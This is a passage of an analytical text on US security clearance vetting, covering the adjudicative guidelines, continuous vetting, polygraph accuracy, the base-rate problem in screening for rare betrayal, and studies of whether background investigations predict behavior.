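Besides granting or denying a clearance, an adjudicator can grant it with a warning or with conditions such as regular financial statements or counseling. An agency can also waive a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the security concern, though this is somewhat at odds with the rule that every doubt must be settled against the applicant.

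### One applicant under the guidelines

Suppose a contractor sponsors Paul, a 36-year-old software engineer, for a Top Secret job. He owes $31,000 on credit cards after eight months without work. His wife is a Portuguese citizen whose parents live in Lisbon. He used cocaine a few times, most recently three years ago, and smoked cannabis until 14 months ago.

The debts come under Guideline F. Losing his job was largely beyond Paul's control, but that helps him only if he also acted responsibly. If he called his creditors and began repaying them before he applied, the adjudicator will probably conclude that he is recovering from bad luck. Ignoring their letters and buying a new car would suggest poor self-control, even if he owed the same amount.

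Paul's marriage comes under Guideline B. The adjudicator asks whether Paul might ever have to choose between his wife's family and the United States, and whether anyone could use the family to pressure him. The country matters, so a father-in-law who worked for a state-owned company in Shanghai would make the case harder, even if he had done nothing wrong. Paul's lifelong ties to the United States count in his favor.

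Paul, a hypothetical applicant for a clearance, stopped using drugs 14 months ago. Guideline H sets no fixed waiting period after drug use, so the adjudicator has to decide whether 14 months is long enough. Paul can strengthen his case by avoiding the friends he used drugs with and signing a statement that any future use is grounds for revocation. If he were still smoking cannabis illegally on weekends, the Bond Amendment would prohibit the agency from granting him a clearance.

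The adjudicator then has to consider these problems together. The debts could give Paul a motive to sell secrets, and his in-laws could give a foreign service a way to approach him. But if the debts came from a spell of unemployment that is now over, and he has stopped using drugs, his problems may reflect a bad period in his life and not a continuing risk. One adjudicator might approve him on condition that he submits financial statements, while another might deny him under the rule on doubt, and both could defend their decisions under the guidelines.

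Suppose Paul leaves the cannabis off his questionnaire. If an old roommate mentions it to an investigator, the lie may hurt him more than the drug use would have. If nobody mentions it, his file looks cleaner than that of an honest applicant with the same history, so the guidelines reward candor only insofar as investigators can detect omissions.

### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades, agencies reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years and people with Top Secret clearances every five. In 2017 the Defense Department extended the Top Secret interval to six years because it had too many unfinished cases. A clearance holder could run up new debts or get arrested soon after one review, and investigators might not find out until the next.

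Continuous vetting uses automated record checks. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, these checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person is eligible. The government has introduced them in stages, and the current version for people in national security posts also covers suspicious financial activity and foreign travel.

DCSA (2022) describes four steps:

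1. *Alert.* A record, such as an arrest, meets a threshold that DCSA has set, and the system notifies the agency.
2. *Assessment.* An analyst confirms that the record belongs to the clearance holder and decides whether it deserves further investigation.
3. *Investigation.* If it does, staff gather the facts, including anything that might mitigate the concern.
4. *Determination.* An adjudicator decides whether the person should keep the clearance.

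No one loses a clearance because of an alert alone. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a trade blog article, describes an alert as an unvalidated match in a record check. A suspension is an interim measure, and only a final adverse decision leads to a hearing.

William Lietzau, then the director of DCSA, gave two examples of what the system could do (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In one, an alert showed that police had a warrant for a federal employee accused of attempted murder. DCSA validated the alert five and a half years before the employee's next reinvestigation and helped police find him. In the other, the system revealed that another agency was investigating a federal employee over a possible terrorist plot. The agency chose these successes, but they show how the checks help. In both cases, some part of government already suspected the employee, and through the system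 the people responsible for the employee's clearance found out.

### What clearance holders must report

Record checks miss a lot, so clearance holders also have to report on themselves. The current requirements, in ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 3, took effect in June 2017. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Attention Security Managers and FSOs* explains that holders must get approval before personal travel abroad. They must also report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or obligation, and contacts with foreigners in which they share personal information.

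A clearance holder has five business days to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico. The holder must report a foreign contact "as soon as possible", and Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* that this standard sets no fixed number of days.

A clearance holder who befriends a Brazilian colleague has to judge when the acquaintance has become a relationship they must report. Failing to report it when required can count against them under Guideline B, even if the friendship is harmless.

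### What automated checks miss

Databases record events such as arrests, bankruptcies and border crossings, so they can't show that someone has privately decided to betray an employer. If Paul grows bitter about a missed promotion and starts thinking about selling secrets, no record changes until he does something that leaves a trace.

Much harmful conduct leaves no trace in these databases either. Paul could drink alone every night, lose cash at a friend's poker table, take classified papers home in his bag, or meet a foreign intelligence officer at a local restaurant. Most foreign contacts produce no public record, so security officers depend on reports from the holder or a colleague, or on a counterintelligence investigation, to learn of them.

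Luckey and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately keep their behavior below the level that triggers an alert. Few monitoring programs had a technical way to assess personality or behavior that might precede violence or theft, according to Federal News Network's *Enrolling more security clearance holders in continuous evaluation could save billions*, which cites the same study.

The checks also flag innocent people. Someone may have missed several card payments only because a child needed an operation. Managers of one intelligence research program told the RAND team in 2017 that false alarms had overwhelmed existing detection systems.

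In a 2012 pilot with defense contractors, automated checks found 35 cases that traditional Top Secret investigations had missed, and the traditional investigations found 23 that the automated checks had missed. Each case involved some security concern, such as debt, but not necessarily betrayal. The results suggest that the two methods find partly different people, which is a reason to use both.

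### RAND's case for continuous monitoring

Luckey and colleagues argued in 2019 that continuous evaluation, as officials then called it, would probably improve vetting and could cost much less than repeated investigations. Vendors quoted them prices from 20 cents to $5 per employee per month.

Both systems require an initial investigation. For a Top Secret holder who stays for 25 years, four reinvestigations at six-year intervals would then cost 4 × $5,596, or about $22,400, while monitoring at the highest price, $5 a month, would cost $5 × 12 × 25, or $1,500. For a Secret holder, two reinvestigations would cost only $866, less than monitoring at that price. Across 5.1 million clearance holders, the RAND team estimated that monitoring would produce a net saving of nearly $28 billion over 25 years.

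That figure is best read as a rough guess. The team assumed that people keep the same clearance for the whole period and that monitoring replaces every reinvestigation. It used vendors' prices and left out the cost of following up alerts. That omission now looks serious because, in the spring of 2026, DCSA's inventory of alerts that needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

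The study said continuous evaluation could improve the existing system but not completely replace it. Yet most of its projected savings came from dropping reinvestigations, and the pilot with contractors suggests that something would be lost without them.

The team argued that monitoring might intrude less on privacy than the old system. Investigators already looked at the same kinds of records, only less often. Automated checks could spare people with clean records any human review, and the new system could hide their names until something triggered an alert.

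This argument is reasonable about how many people have a stranger reading their files, but less persuasive about surveillance. A review every six years leaves a person mostly alone in between, while continuous vetting never stops. The argument also depends on the range of records staying the same, and the RAND team recommended studying access to local criminal records and mental health information. Some clearance holders might prefer an occasional interview to permanent monitoring, even if no human looks at the results.

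Luckey and colleagues acknowledged that the effectiveness of these programs remained obscure because most pilot results were not public.

### Trusted Workforce 2.0 in late 2026

The government began its current reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. It aims to let people start work sooner, reduce waste, manage risk better and make vetting easier to deal with. The most recent detailed figures, which run to the end of June 2026, show that the rules have changed faster than the technology that supports them.

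At the end of that month, DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation, with a few exceptions. It will finish the reinvestigations already under way but will otherwise enroll people in continuous vetting. Clearance holders still have to update their questionnaires every five years, and an alert can still lead to a full investigation.

Other changes have only begun. The government is replacing its five investigative tiers with three. In April, the FBI became the first agency to win approval for investigations under the new standards, and the others are supposed to follow by September 2027. A single questionnaire will replace three forms that date back more than 30 years, but agencies had collected only a little over 300 copies of it by the end of June.

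Everyone in a national security position is now in continuous vetting, but not yet in its most advanced version, which the Performance Accountability Council expects in fiscal year 2028. Agencies missed a September 2025 deadline to enroll people in other positions of public trust. The council rates its progress on managing risk, one of its four goals, as "poor" and its progress on the other three as "fair". It attributes the "poor" rating to delays in improving continuous vetting.

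Much of the delay comes from one computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which is meant to support the whole process from application to monitoring. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, described its problems to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. The Defense Department began developing NBIS in 2016 and originally planned to finish it in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*, DCSA paused development in early 2024 and then decided to modernize old code instead of building everything from scratch. Between 2017 and 2024, the department spent $1.3 billion to keep older systems running.

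In February 2026, GAO found that NBIS still had no reliable schedule, and it recommended changes to bring NBIS's planning up to accepted standards. Two months earlier, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) had reported serious reliability problems in the data officials use to oversee clearances, so the reform's own progress figures deserve some caution.

Officials have also been slow to measure whether continuous vetting works. GAO recommended performance measures in 2017, and ODNI agreed. GAO found that by 2021 ODNI had postponed the work until the system is fully in place, which the Performance Accountability Council now schedules for September 2028. Contractors want figures sooner, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, September 2026) reported complaints that unresolved alerts were keeping cleared employees from moving to new jobs and that employers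 did not know how long DCSA would take to resolve them.

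## How rare betrayal limits any screening test

Very few of the people officials screen will ever betray anyone. When offenders are that rare, even a fairly good test flags far more innocent people than guilty ones, and measuring the vetting programs carefully would not change that.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agency screens N people and wants to know what share of those it flags are offenders. It needs the base rate of offenders (*p*), the screen's sensitivity (*s*), and its false-positive rate (*f*), which is the share of innocent people it flags.

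The screen correctly flags N × *p* × *s* offenders. Since 1 − *p* is the share of people who are innocent, it wrongly flags N × (1 − *p*) × *f* of them. N cancels out, and the share of flagged people who are true offenders is:

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

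The calculation is often easier in odds. The ratio of offenders to innocent people is *p* to 1 − *p* before the test, and it is *s*/*f* times as high among the people the test flags. If a test flags 80 percent of offenders and 16 percent of everyone else, *s*/*f* is 5. Odds of 1 to 999 then become 5 to 999, so a flagged person is still almost certainly innocent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

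The best-known example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review focused on screening employees at the Energy Department's laboratories. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the chart whether the person is lying. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be.

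Someone also has to choose a threshold, meaning how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. The council compared a strict threshold with a lenient one:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

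Under the strict threshold, the agency has to find 8 spies among 1,606 people who failed. The lenient threshold spares nearly all the loyal employees but lets 8 of the 10 spies through. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without testing anyone would be correct 99.9 percent of the time.

Passing the lenient test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The National Research Council nevertheless found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion.

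The same test looks much better when police use it on suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones fail under the strict threshold, so a failure is right 83 percent of the time. With the test's properties fixed at 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false-positive rate, the result depends entirely on the base rate:

| Offenders in the population | Share of flagged people who are offenders |
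|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% |

A better test would help, but it would need a very low rate of false positives. For even half of the flagged employees to be spies, a test that caught 8 of the 10 spies could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 1 in 1,250. The council stressed that its conclusions apply to any technique of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with a questionnaire or a brain scan does not avoid the problem.

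### How accurate is the polygraph?

The council measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The spy example assumed an accuracy of 0.90.

The research appears to come close to that. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 across 7 sets from real investigations, but thought both figures were probably too high.

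Most laboratory volunteers were students, military trainees or other people who were easy to recruit, and researchers typically had some of them commit a mock crime and lie about it. Almost none of them risked losing a career. When the threshold was set so that about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent, depending on the study.

Field studies have real stakes, but researchers often don't know who was lying. Many studies rely on confessions to establish guilt, but the test result can influence who confesses. Suppose an examiner tests ten guilty suspects with a machine no better than a coin toss. Five fail, he interrogates them, and two confess. The five who pass go home without being interrogated, and none of them confesses. A researcher who counts only the confirmed cases finds two guilty suspects, both of whom failed the test, and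 wrongly concludes that the machine detects every guilty suspect.

Nearly all of this evidence is also about specific incidents, such as whether someone took a particular file, but screening questions are much vaguer. An employee who once mentioned work to her husband may feel guilty when an examiner asks whether she has ever revealed classified information, while a colleague who did the same thing may not think of it.

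Only a handful of studies came closer to screening. A Defense Department study of a test for espionage and sabotage reported an accuracy of 0.90. But when examiners in that research wrongly judged someone deceptive, they could look for another explanation and drop the person from the study, which made false positives seem rarer than they were. The one study of real screening that the council found covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and reported an accuracy of 0.81. The questions concerned convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, not espionage.

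The council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat them. It thought polygraph screening was almost certainly less accurate.

Countermeasures, or deliberate efforts to beat the test, could lower the polygraph's accuracy further. According to the National Research Council, people can consciously alter every bodily response the polygraph measures, and research suggested that they could learn to do so successfully. Nobody had established how often trained examiners would notice. Trained spies have the most reason to learn countermeasures, so the test may perform worst against the people it is meant to catch.

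### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of the polygraph reply that this leaves out much of its value. A spy may avoid jobs that require a test, and an employee who believes the machine works may admit things that no investigator would have found. The National Research Council heard that John Walker's Soviet handlers told him to refuse promotion to any position that required a polygraph. If that is true, the requirement kept him out of some posts even though he was never tested.

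These benefits are plausible, but they depend on what people believe about the machine, not on whether it works. The council compared this effect to that of a burglar alarm sticker on a house with no alarm. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real, and no good research on what makes polygraph screening deter people.

Confessions can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Of the first 2,000 people the Energy Department screened, 85 had charts that suggested deception. All 85 admitted minor infractions, and examiners then cleared them. Some program officials took this as proof that the test was highly accurate. But the council had often heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor infraction, so examiners might have gotten just as many admissions from 85 people who passed by pressing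 them as hard.

A small confession can protect a spy. In several studies, polygraph examiners could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. An examiner may therefore press a spy about the wrong subject, hear a confession about a document left on a desk, and conclude that this explains the suspicious chart.

The polygraph deters best when everyone trusts it, but security officials who trust it may relax other precautions. They can't easily convince employees that it works while doubting it themselves, especially since they take the same tests.

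### Later reviews and current use

Cumming (2007), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, reported to Congress that in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. According to a later edition of this Congressional Research Service report, the change reduced the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

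Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, combined 138 datasets and concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to the field, although they acknowledged problems in the profession that lower accuracy in practice. One of the three worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

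This dispute matters less for screening than it seems. Proponents often claim an accuracy of 90 percent or better. Suppose the polygraph does catch 90 percent of liars and clear 90 percent of truthful people. Among the 10,000 employees, it would flag 9 spies and 999 loyal people, so more than 99 percent of those flagged would still be loyal.

Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the polygraph remains central to clearances in many American national security agencies. He says agencies have halted clearances after people reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody had documented any disqualifying behavior. The adjudicative guidelines forbid denying a clearance based solely on a polygraph chart, but a stalled application can cost someone a job without a formal denial.

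The Trump administration has also used polygraphs to look for leakers. *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers* (Lyn, 2026) relays a report about the tests, though an FBI spokesman declined to comment on whether the director had ordered them. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* (Swan, Entous and Haberman) describes a larger Pentagon inquiry into leaks about munitions shortages during the Iran war.

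A leak inquiry is a better use of the test than general screening, because somebody did leak and the questions can be specific. It still produces many false alarms. If one of 50 people leaked, and the test has the 80 and 16 percent rates used above, about 8 innocent people will fail, and the leaker has a one in five chance of passing.

### One betrayer among 200 approvers

Suppose a company has 200 people who approve the actions of its AI systems, and one of them would betray it. This assumed rate of betrayal is five times the rate in the council's example.

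The company gives everyone a test that flags 80 percent of betrayers and 16 percent of others. On average, it flags about 32 of the 199 loyal people (0.16 × 199). It misses the betrayer one time in five. When it flags him, he is one of about 33 people flagged, and nothing in the test results distinguishes him from the rest.

The company can't tell from the number of people flagged whether it has a betrayer. If all 200 approvers were loyal, the test would still flag about 32 of them. Chance could easily move that number by five in either direction, which would hide the effect of one betrayer.

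Repeating the test every year and acting on any failure would wrongly flag more loyal staff. If each year's errors were independent, a loyal approver would have a 58 percent chance of failing at least once in five years (1 − 0.84⁵). In practice, the same anxious people would probably fail repeatedly, and a betrayer who had learned to beat the test might pass every time.

### Several screens in sequence

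Doctors face a similar problem with rare diseases. They often start with a cheap test that flags too many people, then give a more accurate and expensive test only to those who failed the first. An agency can do the same. If the company gives its flagged approvers a second test, and then a third to those who fail again, the averages are as follows, provided each test has the same 80 and 16 percent rates and its errors are independent of the others':

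| Tests failed | Loyal people still flagged | Chance the betrayer is still flagged | Share of flagged people who are betrayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 80% | 2.5% |
| Two | 5 | 64% | 11% |
| Three | 0.8 | 51% | 39% |

Sequential screening nearly eliminates the false alarms, but it also lowers the chance of catching the betrayer from 80 to 51 percent, because passing any one test clears him. To catch more offenders as well, the early tests have to be very sensitive, so they will flag more people at the start.

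How much a second test adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. Two tests that both respond to nervousness will flag many of the same nervous people, so the second will add little. Checking bank records after a polygraph is more promising, because being nervous during the polygraph doesn't change what the records show.

Continuous vetting already works in stages. An automated alert comes first, and an investigation follows only if an analyst thinks the alert deserves one. The later stage is difficult. A biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer, but the National Research Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could do the same for espionage. That leaves a detailed investigation, which is expensive and may find nothing on someone who has not yet done anything wrong.

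### Cheap responses and common problems

The harm done by a false positive depends on what happens to the person flagged. Let H be the harm prevented by removing a betrayer, and C the harm done by removing a loyal approver. Removing everyone who fails the first test is worthwhile on average if 0.8 × H is greater than 32 × C, that is, if H is more than 40 times C. Dismissing 32 trained people does a lot of harm. Taking them off approvals for two weeks on full pay does much less, and when a betrayer could cause a catastrophe, H may easily be more than 40 times C.

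This is a good argument for temporary removal, which the nuclear program calls suspension, but suspension works much better against impairment than against betrayal. An approver who is drunk or exhausted today may be fit next week, so the suspension itself removes most of the danger. A betrayer is just as dangerous when he comes back. Unless investigators use the time to find evidence against him, the company has only delayed him and inconvenienced 32 loyal colleagues.

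Screening also works better when the problem is more common. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 200 approvers are dependent on alcohol, and that a questionnaire again flags 80 percent of those with the problem and 16 percent of those without it. It flags 8 of the 10 and about 30 others, so roughly one flagged person in five is dependent. A clinician can interview all 38 in a few days and order blood tests. Those who are dependent can get treatment and perhaps return to work, and the company can improve the questionnaire by comparing its results with the diagnoses. It can't improve a test for betrayal this way, because it almost never learns which of the people it flagged would have betrayed it.

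Screening therefore suits problems that are fairly common, that a second test can confirm, and that temporary removal from duty can help fix. Alcohol and drug problems fit this description best. Serious debt often does too, if the aim is to find people who need help with money rather than to guess who would sell secrets. Screening is poorly suited to finding the rare person who intends betrayal or sabotage, especially one who has left no trace and knows how the test works. Against that danger, the council favored measures other than employee screening that make espionage harder to commit and easier to detect.

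## Studies of whether screening predicts behavior

The error rates in the example of the 200 approvers came from a calculation about the polygraph. Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for background investigations, although the government relies on these investigations to clear millions of people. Researchers have instead studied outcomes that are easier to observe, such as whether recruits leave the service early, whether employees steal from shops, or whether two adjudicators reach the same decision about a file.

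### The missing study

In 2009 Jerard Kehoe and colleagues wrote the groundwork for a review of the research behind the adjudicative guidelines. Their paper was part of a larger reexamination, written mainly by the contractor ManTech, that ODNI released in 2016. The reviewers ranked evidence by how close it came to the harm that clearances exist to prevent:

- Level 1 evidence concerns specific security offenses, from minor violations to espionage.
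- Level 2 evidence concerns similar misconduct, such as counterproductive behavior at work.
- Level 3 evidence concerns other factors of interest, such as whether a personality inventory predicts later trouble.

The most useful Level 1 study would score the issues that investigators found in a group of applicants, follow those people for years, and correlate the scores with how they later handled secrets. Kehoe and colleagues found no such study. They reported a "paucity of Level 1 evidence" and concluded that any defense of the guidelines would have to rest on something other than statistics linking particular behaviors to security offenses.

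No published study seems to have filled the gap since, though agencies may hold unreleased results. The most likely source of such a study is the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 to do research on vetting. In 2019 PERSEREC researchers assessed whether psychological screening of every Defense Department applicant could prevent insider attacks, relying on existing literature and interviews with experts. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* lists another literature review, on the prediction of misconduct, from October 2022. Neither project measured whether screening predicts behavior. The existing research also "often varies" in its adherence to scientific principles, according to a summary in NCSC's *Reports*, an archive of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The summary describes guidelines that a group of government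 behavioral scientists wrote for the field in 2012 at PERSEREC's request.

In Kehoe and colleagues' larger sample of 4,247 applicants, foreign influence accounted for 33.1 percent of the issues and allegiance for only one issue. Even if someone had followed all of these applicants for decades, the study could not have shown anything about allegiance, because one case is too few. Foreign influence is common enough to study, but it often reflects whom an applicant married or where his parents live, and few people with relatives abroad will ever sell a secret.

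### Statistics, experience and argument

The ODNI reviewers accepted three ways to validate a warning sign, looking first for statistics, then for enough accumulated experience, and finally for an argument so basic that it seemed self-evident. Past spying for another country is an obvious reason to deny someone a clearance, even without a study. The lack of statistics matters more for a bankruptcy or a brother abroad, because it is much less obvious how much weight to give them.

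They did find informative research on related behavior, and concluded from it that persistent binge drinking deserves about as much weight as alcohol dependence, and that drug use in adolescence is not a risk if it stops before adulthood. The finding on adolescent drug use doesn't settle whether the nuclear program's flashback rule is sensible, since that rule presumably guards against a sudden episode on duty rather than bad character.

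Past crime predicts several kinds of later rule-breaking at work, but the reviewers found no direct evidence of how much it raises the chance of a security violation. Adjudicators discount an old offense when the person seems unlikely to repeat it, apparently assuming that someone who won't reoffend is also less likely to mishandle secrets. The reviewers found no study that had tested this assumption, though it may well be true.

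There is better evidence for money trouble as a predictor. The reviewers concluded that it tends to come before security violations, white-collar crime and other misconduct at work, and they offered two explanations. Debt can give a person a reason to sell secrets, or the impulsiveness that gets someone into debt may also make them careless or dishonest with documents. The difference should matter to an adjudicator, because a repayment plan removes the motive but not the impulsiveness. Under Guideline F, the plan counts in the person's favor in either case.

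The evidence on foreign ties supported looking for conflicts between American and foreign attachments, especially when those attachments are part of a person's identity. Dual citizens reported a weaker American identity on average, but language may explain the difference. People can also hold several national identities and move between them without feeling the conflict that the guidelines assume.

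The reviewers commissioned no literature search for Guideline E, on personal conduct, because they considered it too diffuse. This omission is awkward because vetting relies heavily on that guideline to keep applicants honest. The reviewers still judged the guidelines sound in structure and content, though in need of some updating. Their judgment deserves some respect because it drew on officials from 17 agencies and departments as well as outside academics, but it rests mostly on experience and argument.

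### A prediction or a verdict

Kehoe and colleagues also asked whether an adjudicator is supposed to predict how likely an applicant is to betray secrets or judge whether the applicant's record meets a standard. A bar committee makes the second kind of decision when it considers whether a law graduate has the character to practice.

The ODNI reexamination describes adjudication as both predicting behavior and issuing verdicts. It defines the objective as assessing how likely someone is to attract foreign intelligence agents, disclose secrets or otherwise compromise security. It also acknowledges that some of those assessments will be wrong, and calls for adjudicators to be unbiased and competent in applying well-defined criteria, a standard that a committee issuing verdicts could also follow.

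Whether a vetting decision is treated as a prediction or a verdict determines what would count as evidence about it. A researcher can test a verdict immediately by checking whether similar applicants get similar treatment, but testing a prediction requires waiting to see what people do. Some denials are defensible purely as verdicts. The government might refuse anyone who lies on the questionnaire, even if liars were no more likely to leak, because it is entitled to insist on honest answers. But the rule that every doubt goes against the applicant makes sense only if applicants who raise doubts are more dangerous than others, so an agency that relies on this rule is making a prediction, whatever it calls the decision.

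One participant in the discussions with outside experts wanted a model of the act of revealing secrets that covered a person's self-image, the group's norms, the consequences, and how easy it would be to get caught. All of these except self-image depend largely on the workplace, which an investigator can't observe by interviewing an applicant's former neighbors. If those factors matter as much as he thought, even a perfect investigation before hiring would predict only part of what people later do.

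### Looking backward from caught spies

Without that study, the simplest approach is to look for what known spies had in common. PERSEREC has kept a database of them for decades. Katherine Herbig's 2017 report for the center covered 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offenses since 1947 and compared spies from different periods.

Such studies describe well how espionage happens and how it has changed, but they are weak evidence about whom to screen out because they usually lack a comparison group of people who held the same clearances and stayed loyal. For example, most of the spies Herbig studied were men, but so were most of the people with access to secrets for much of that period.

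Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 caught spies had serious money problems. If 60 percent of loyal clearance holders had them too, money problems would not help an adjudicator identify spies. If only 10 percent did, a clearance holder with money problems would be about six times as likely to be a spy as a random clearance holder. With a base rate of 3 spies per 10,000 clearance holders, that person's chance of being a spy would be about 18 in 10,000, so more than 99.8 percent of clearance holders with money problems would still be loyal.

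A comparison group would help only if researchers examined both groups equally closely. After a spy is arrested, investigators look into his finances, marriage and drinking, and interview people who disliked him. Loyal colleagues don't get this scrutiny, so their debts and resentments may go unrecorded.

### A questionnaire for recruits

Crawford and Trent, who worked at a navy research center, reported a more careful test in *Personnel Security Prescreening* (1987), a study they did for PERSEREC. They tested whether a cheap questionnaire could predict which recruits would have problems in their background investigations, so that the services could avoid paying for investigations likely to go badly.

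Crawford and Trent used the Armed Services Applicant Profile, which the Defense Department had developed to predict who would adapt to military life. Its questions cover school, jobs, hobbies, minor misbehavior and smoking, and it takes about an hour to complete. More than 200,000 applicants across the continental United States completed it from December 1984 to February 1985. Crawford and Trent studied the 3,257 who enlisted, passed their service's prescreening for a sensitive job, and had a finished background investigation.

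About 12 percent of these investigations were "issue cases", meaning that investigators had found possible adverse information and expanded their inquiries. The researchers randomly assigned about half the recruits to a group used to build a scoring key. If 60.3 percent of recruits with clean investigations chose a certain answer and only 52.1 percent of the issue cases did, the researchers gave that answer 8.2 points. They ignored differences smaller than five percentage points. They then used the key to score the other half of the recruits, because a key can look accurate in the group used to build it merely by fitting that group's quirks.

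The questionnaire predicted which recruits were issue cases far better than years of education or the military's general aptitude test did. Among recruits with the lowest fifth of scores, 23.6 percent were issue cases, against 4.4 percent in the highest fifth. The headline correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure is statistically adjusted for the sorting of recruits into only two groups of very unequal size, and the unadjusted correlation was 0.22.

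Rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth of recruits would have removed about 42 percent of the issue cases and about 17 percent of the recruits with clean investigations. Recruits with clean investigations would have made up more than three-quarters of those rejected. The ratio of the two rates is about 2.4, roughly half the 5 in the polygraph example. If the questionnaire predicted espionage as well as it predicted issue cases, which nobody has shown, a low score would raise odds of 1 to 999 to about 2.4 to 999.

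The most telling answers were about smoking. Issue cases were more likely to smoke and to have started young. They were also more likely to have a tattoo, to have been suspended from school, or to have lost a civilian job. No adjudicative guideline mentions tobacco, and it would be hard to argue from first principles that smokers are less able to keep secrets. An indicator can therefore work statistically without an obvious reason. It may also stop working when habits change, so a scoring key built on recruits in 1985 would need to be tested again before being used today.

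The larger limitation is that the researchers used one screen to predict the result of another. Crawford and Trent acknowledged this, estimating that perhaps 10 percent of issue cases turned out to have an innocent explanation. Adjudicators could still approve the others. The researchers would have preferred to predict how people handled secrets, but espionage was too rare for any existing test to predict it significantly, and nobody kept central records of lesser security violations.

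They chose issue cases partly because of an earlier analysis by Flyer, who had looked at about 150,000 men who enlisted between fiscal years 1974 and 1978 and had background investigations. He compared how many later left the service early as unsuitable:

| Later discharged as unsuitable | Issue in the investigation | No issue |
|---|---|---|
| Army, high school graduates | 36.2% | 17.7% |
| Army, non-graduates | 54.9% | 34.7% |
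| Navy, high school graduates | 31.8% | 22.6% |
| Navy, non-graduates | 58.8% | 43.7% |

This is about the best available evidence that background investigations help employers predict behavior. The sample is very large, the discharges came after enlistment, and the pattern held in both services. But it is Level 2 evidence, because a man can fail as a soldier without being a security risk. The investigation may also have helped cause some of the discharges. A recruit who fails to get a clearance can lose the job he trained for, and his commander may watch him more closely or have less reason to keep him. Leaving school early also predicted discharge about as well as having an issue did. In the army, a graduate with an issue was hardly more likely to be discharged than a dropout without one.

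### Which sources turn up trouble

In an older and larger study, a working group under the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who then led the American intelligence agencies, collected 5,204 background investigations that ten agencies had decided between October 1978 and January 1979. The DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980) reports that 1,261 of them, or 24 percent, contained adverse information. The agencies decided 254 cases against the applicant, about 5 percent of the total.

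The working group wanted to learn which sources were worth using. It scored each source by dividing the share of cases in which the source produced adverse information by the share in which investigators used it. If agencies ran credit checks in 80 percent of cases and the checks turned up debts in 8 percent of all cases, credit checks would score 0.1. A source that investigators rarely used but that often produced adverse information when they did would score higher. The group also recorded the age of each piece of adverse information to see how far back an investigation needs to go.

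An earlier pilot with five agencies, in 1977, found that interviewing the applicant was productive and that agencies should probably do it more often. Searches of federal records were also productive, but not enough to be the only source or even the main one. Some sources duplicated others, and investigations that covered less than ten years risked missing a significant amount of adverse information.

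The survey can help an agency decide how to allocate investigators' time, but it provides little evidence of whether investigations are worthwhile, because it counts a source as productive when it turns up something adjudicators already consider adverse. A neighbor who reports an affair counts as much as one who reports a theft, even if affairs have no bearing on how people treat secrets. The DCI Security Committee also stated that the survey did not address what background investigations miss. For example, an applicant who hid a gambling habit from everyone was recorded as a clean case.

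The working group also could not count the people who never applied because they knew they would be investigated, though it saw some suggestion that this happened. If many dishonest people stay away for this reason, investigations could be worth their cost even when they rarely catch anybody.

### Integrity tests

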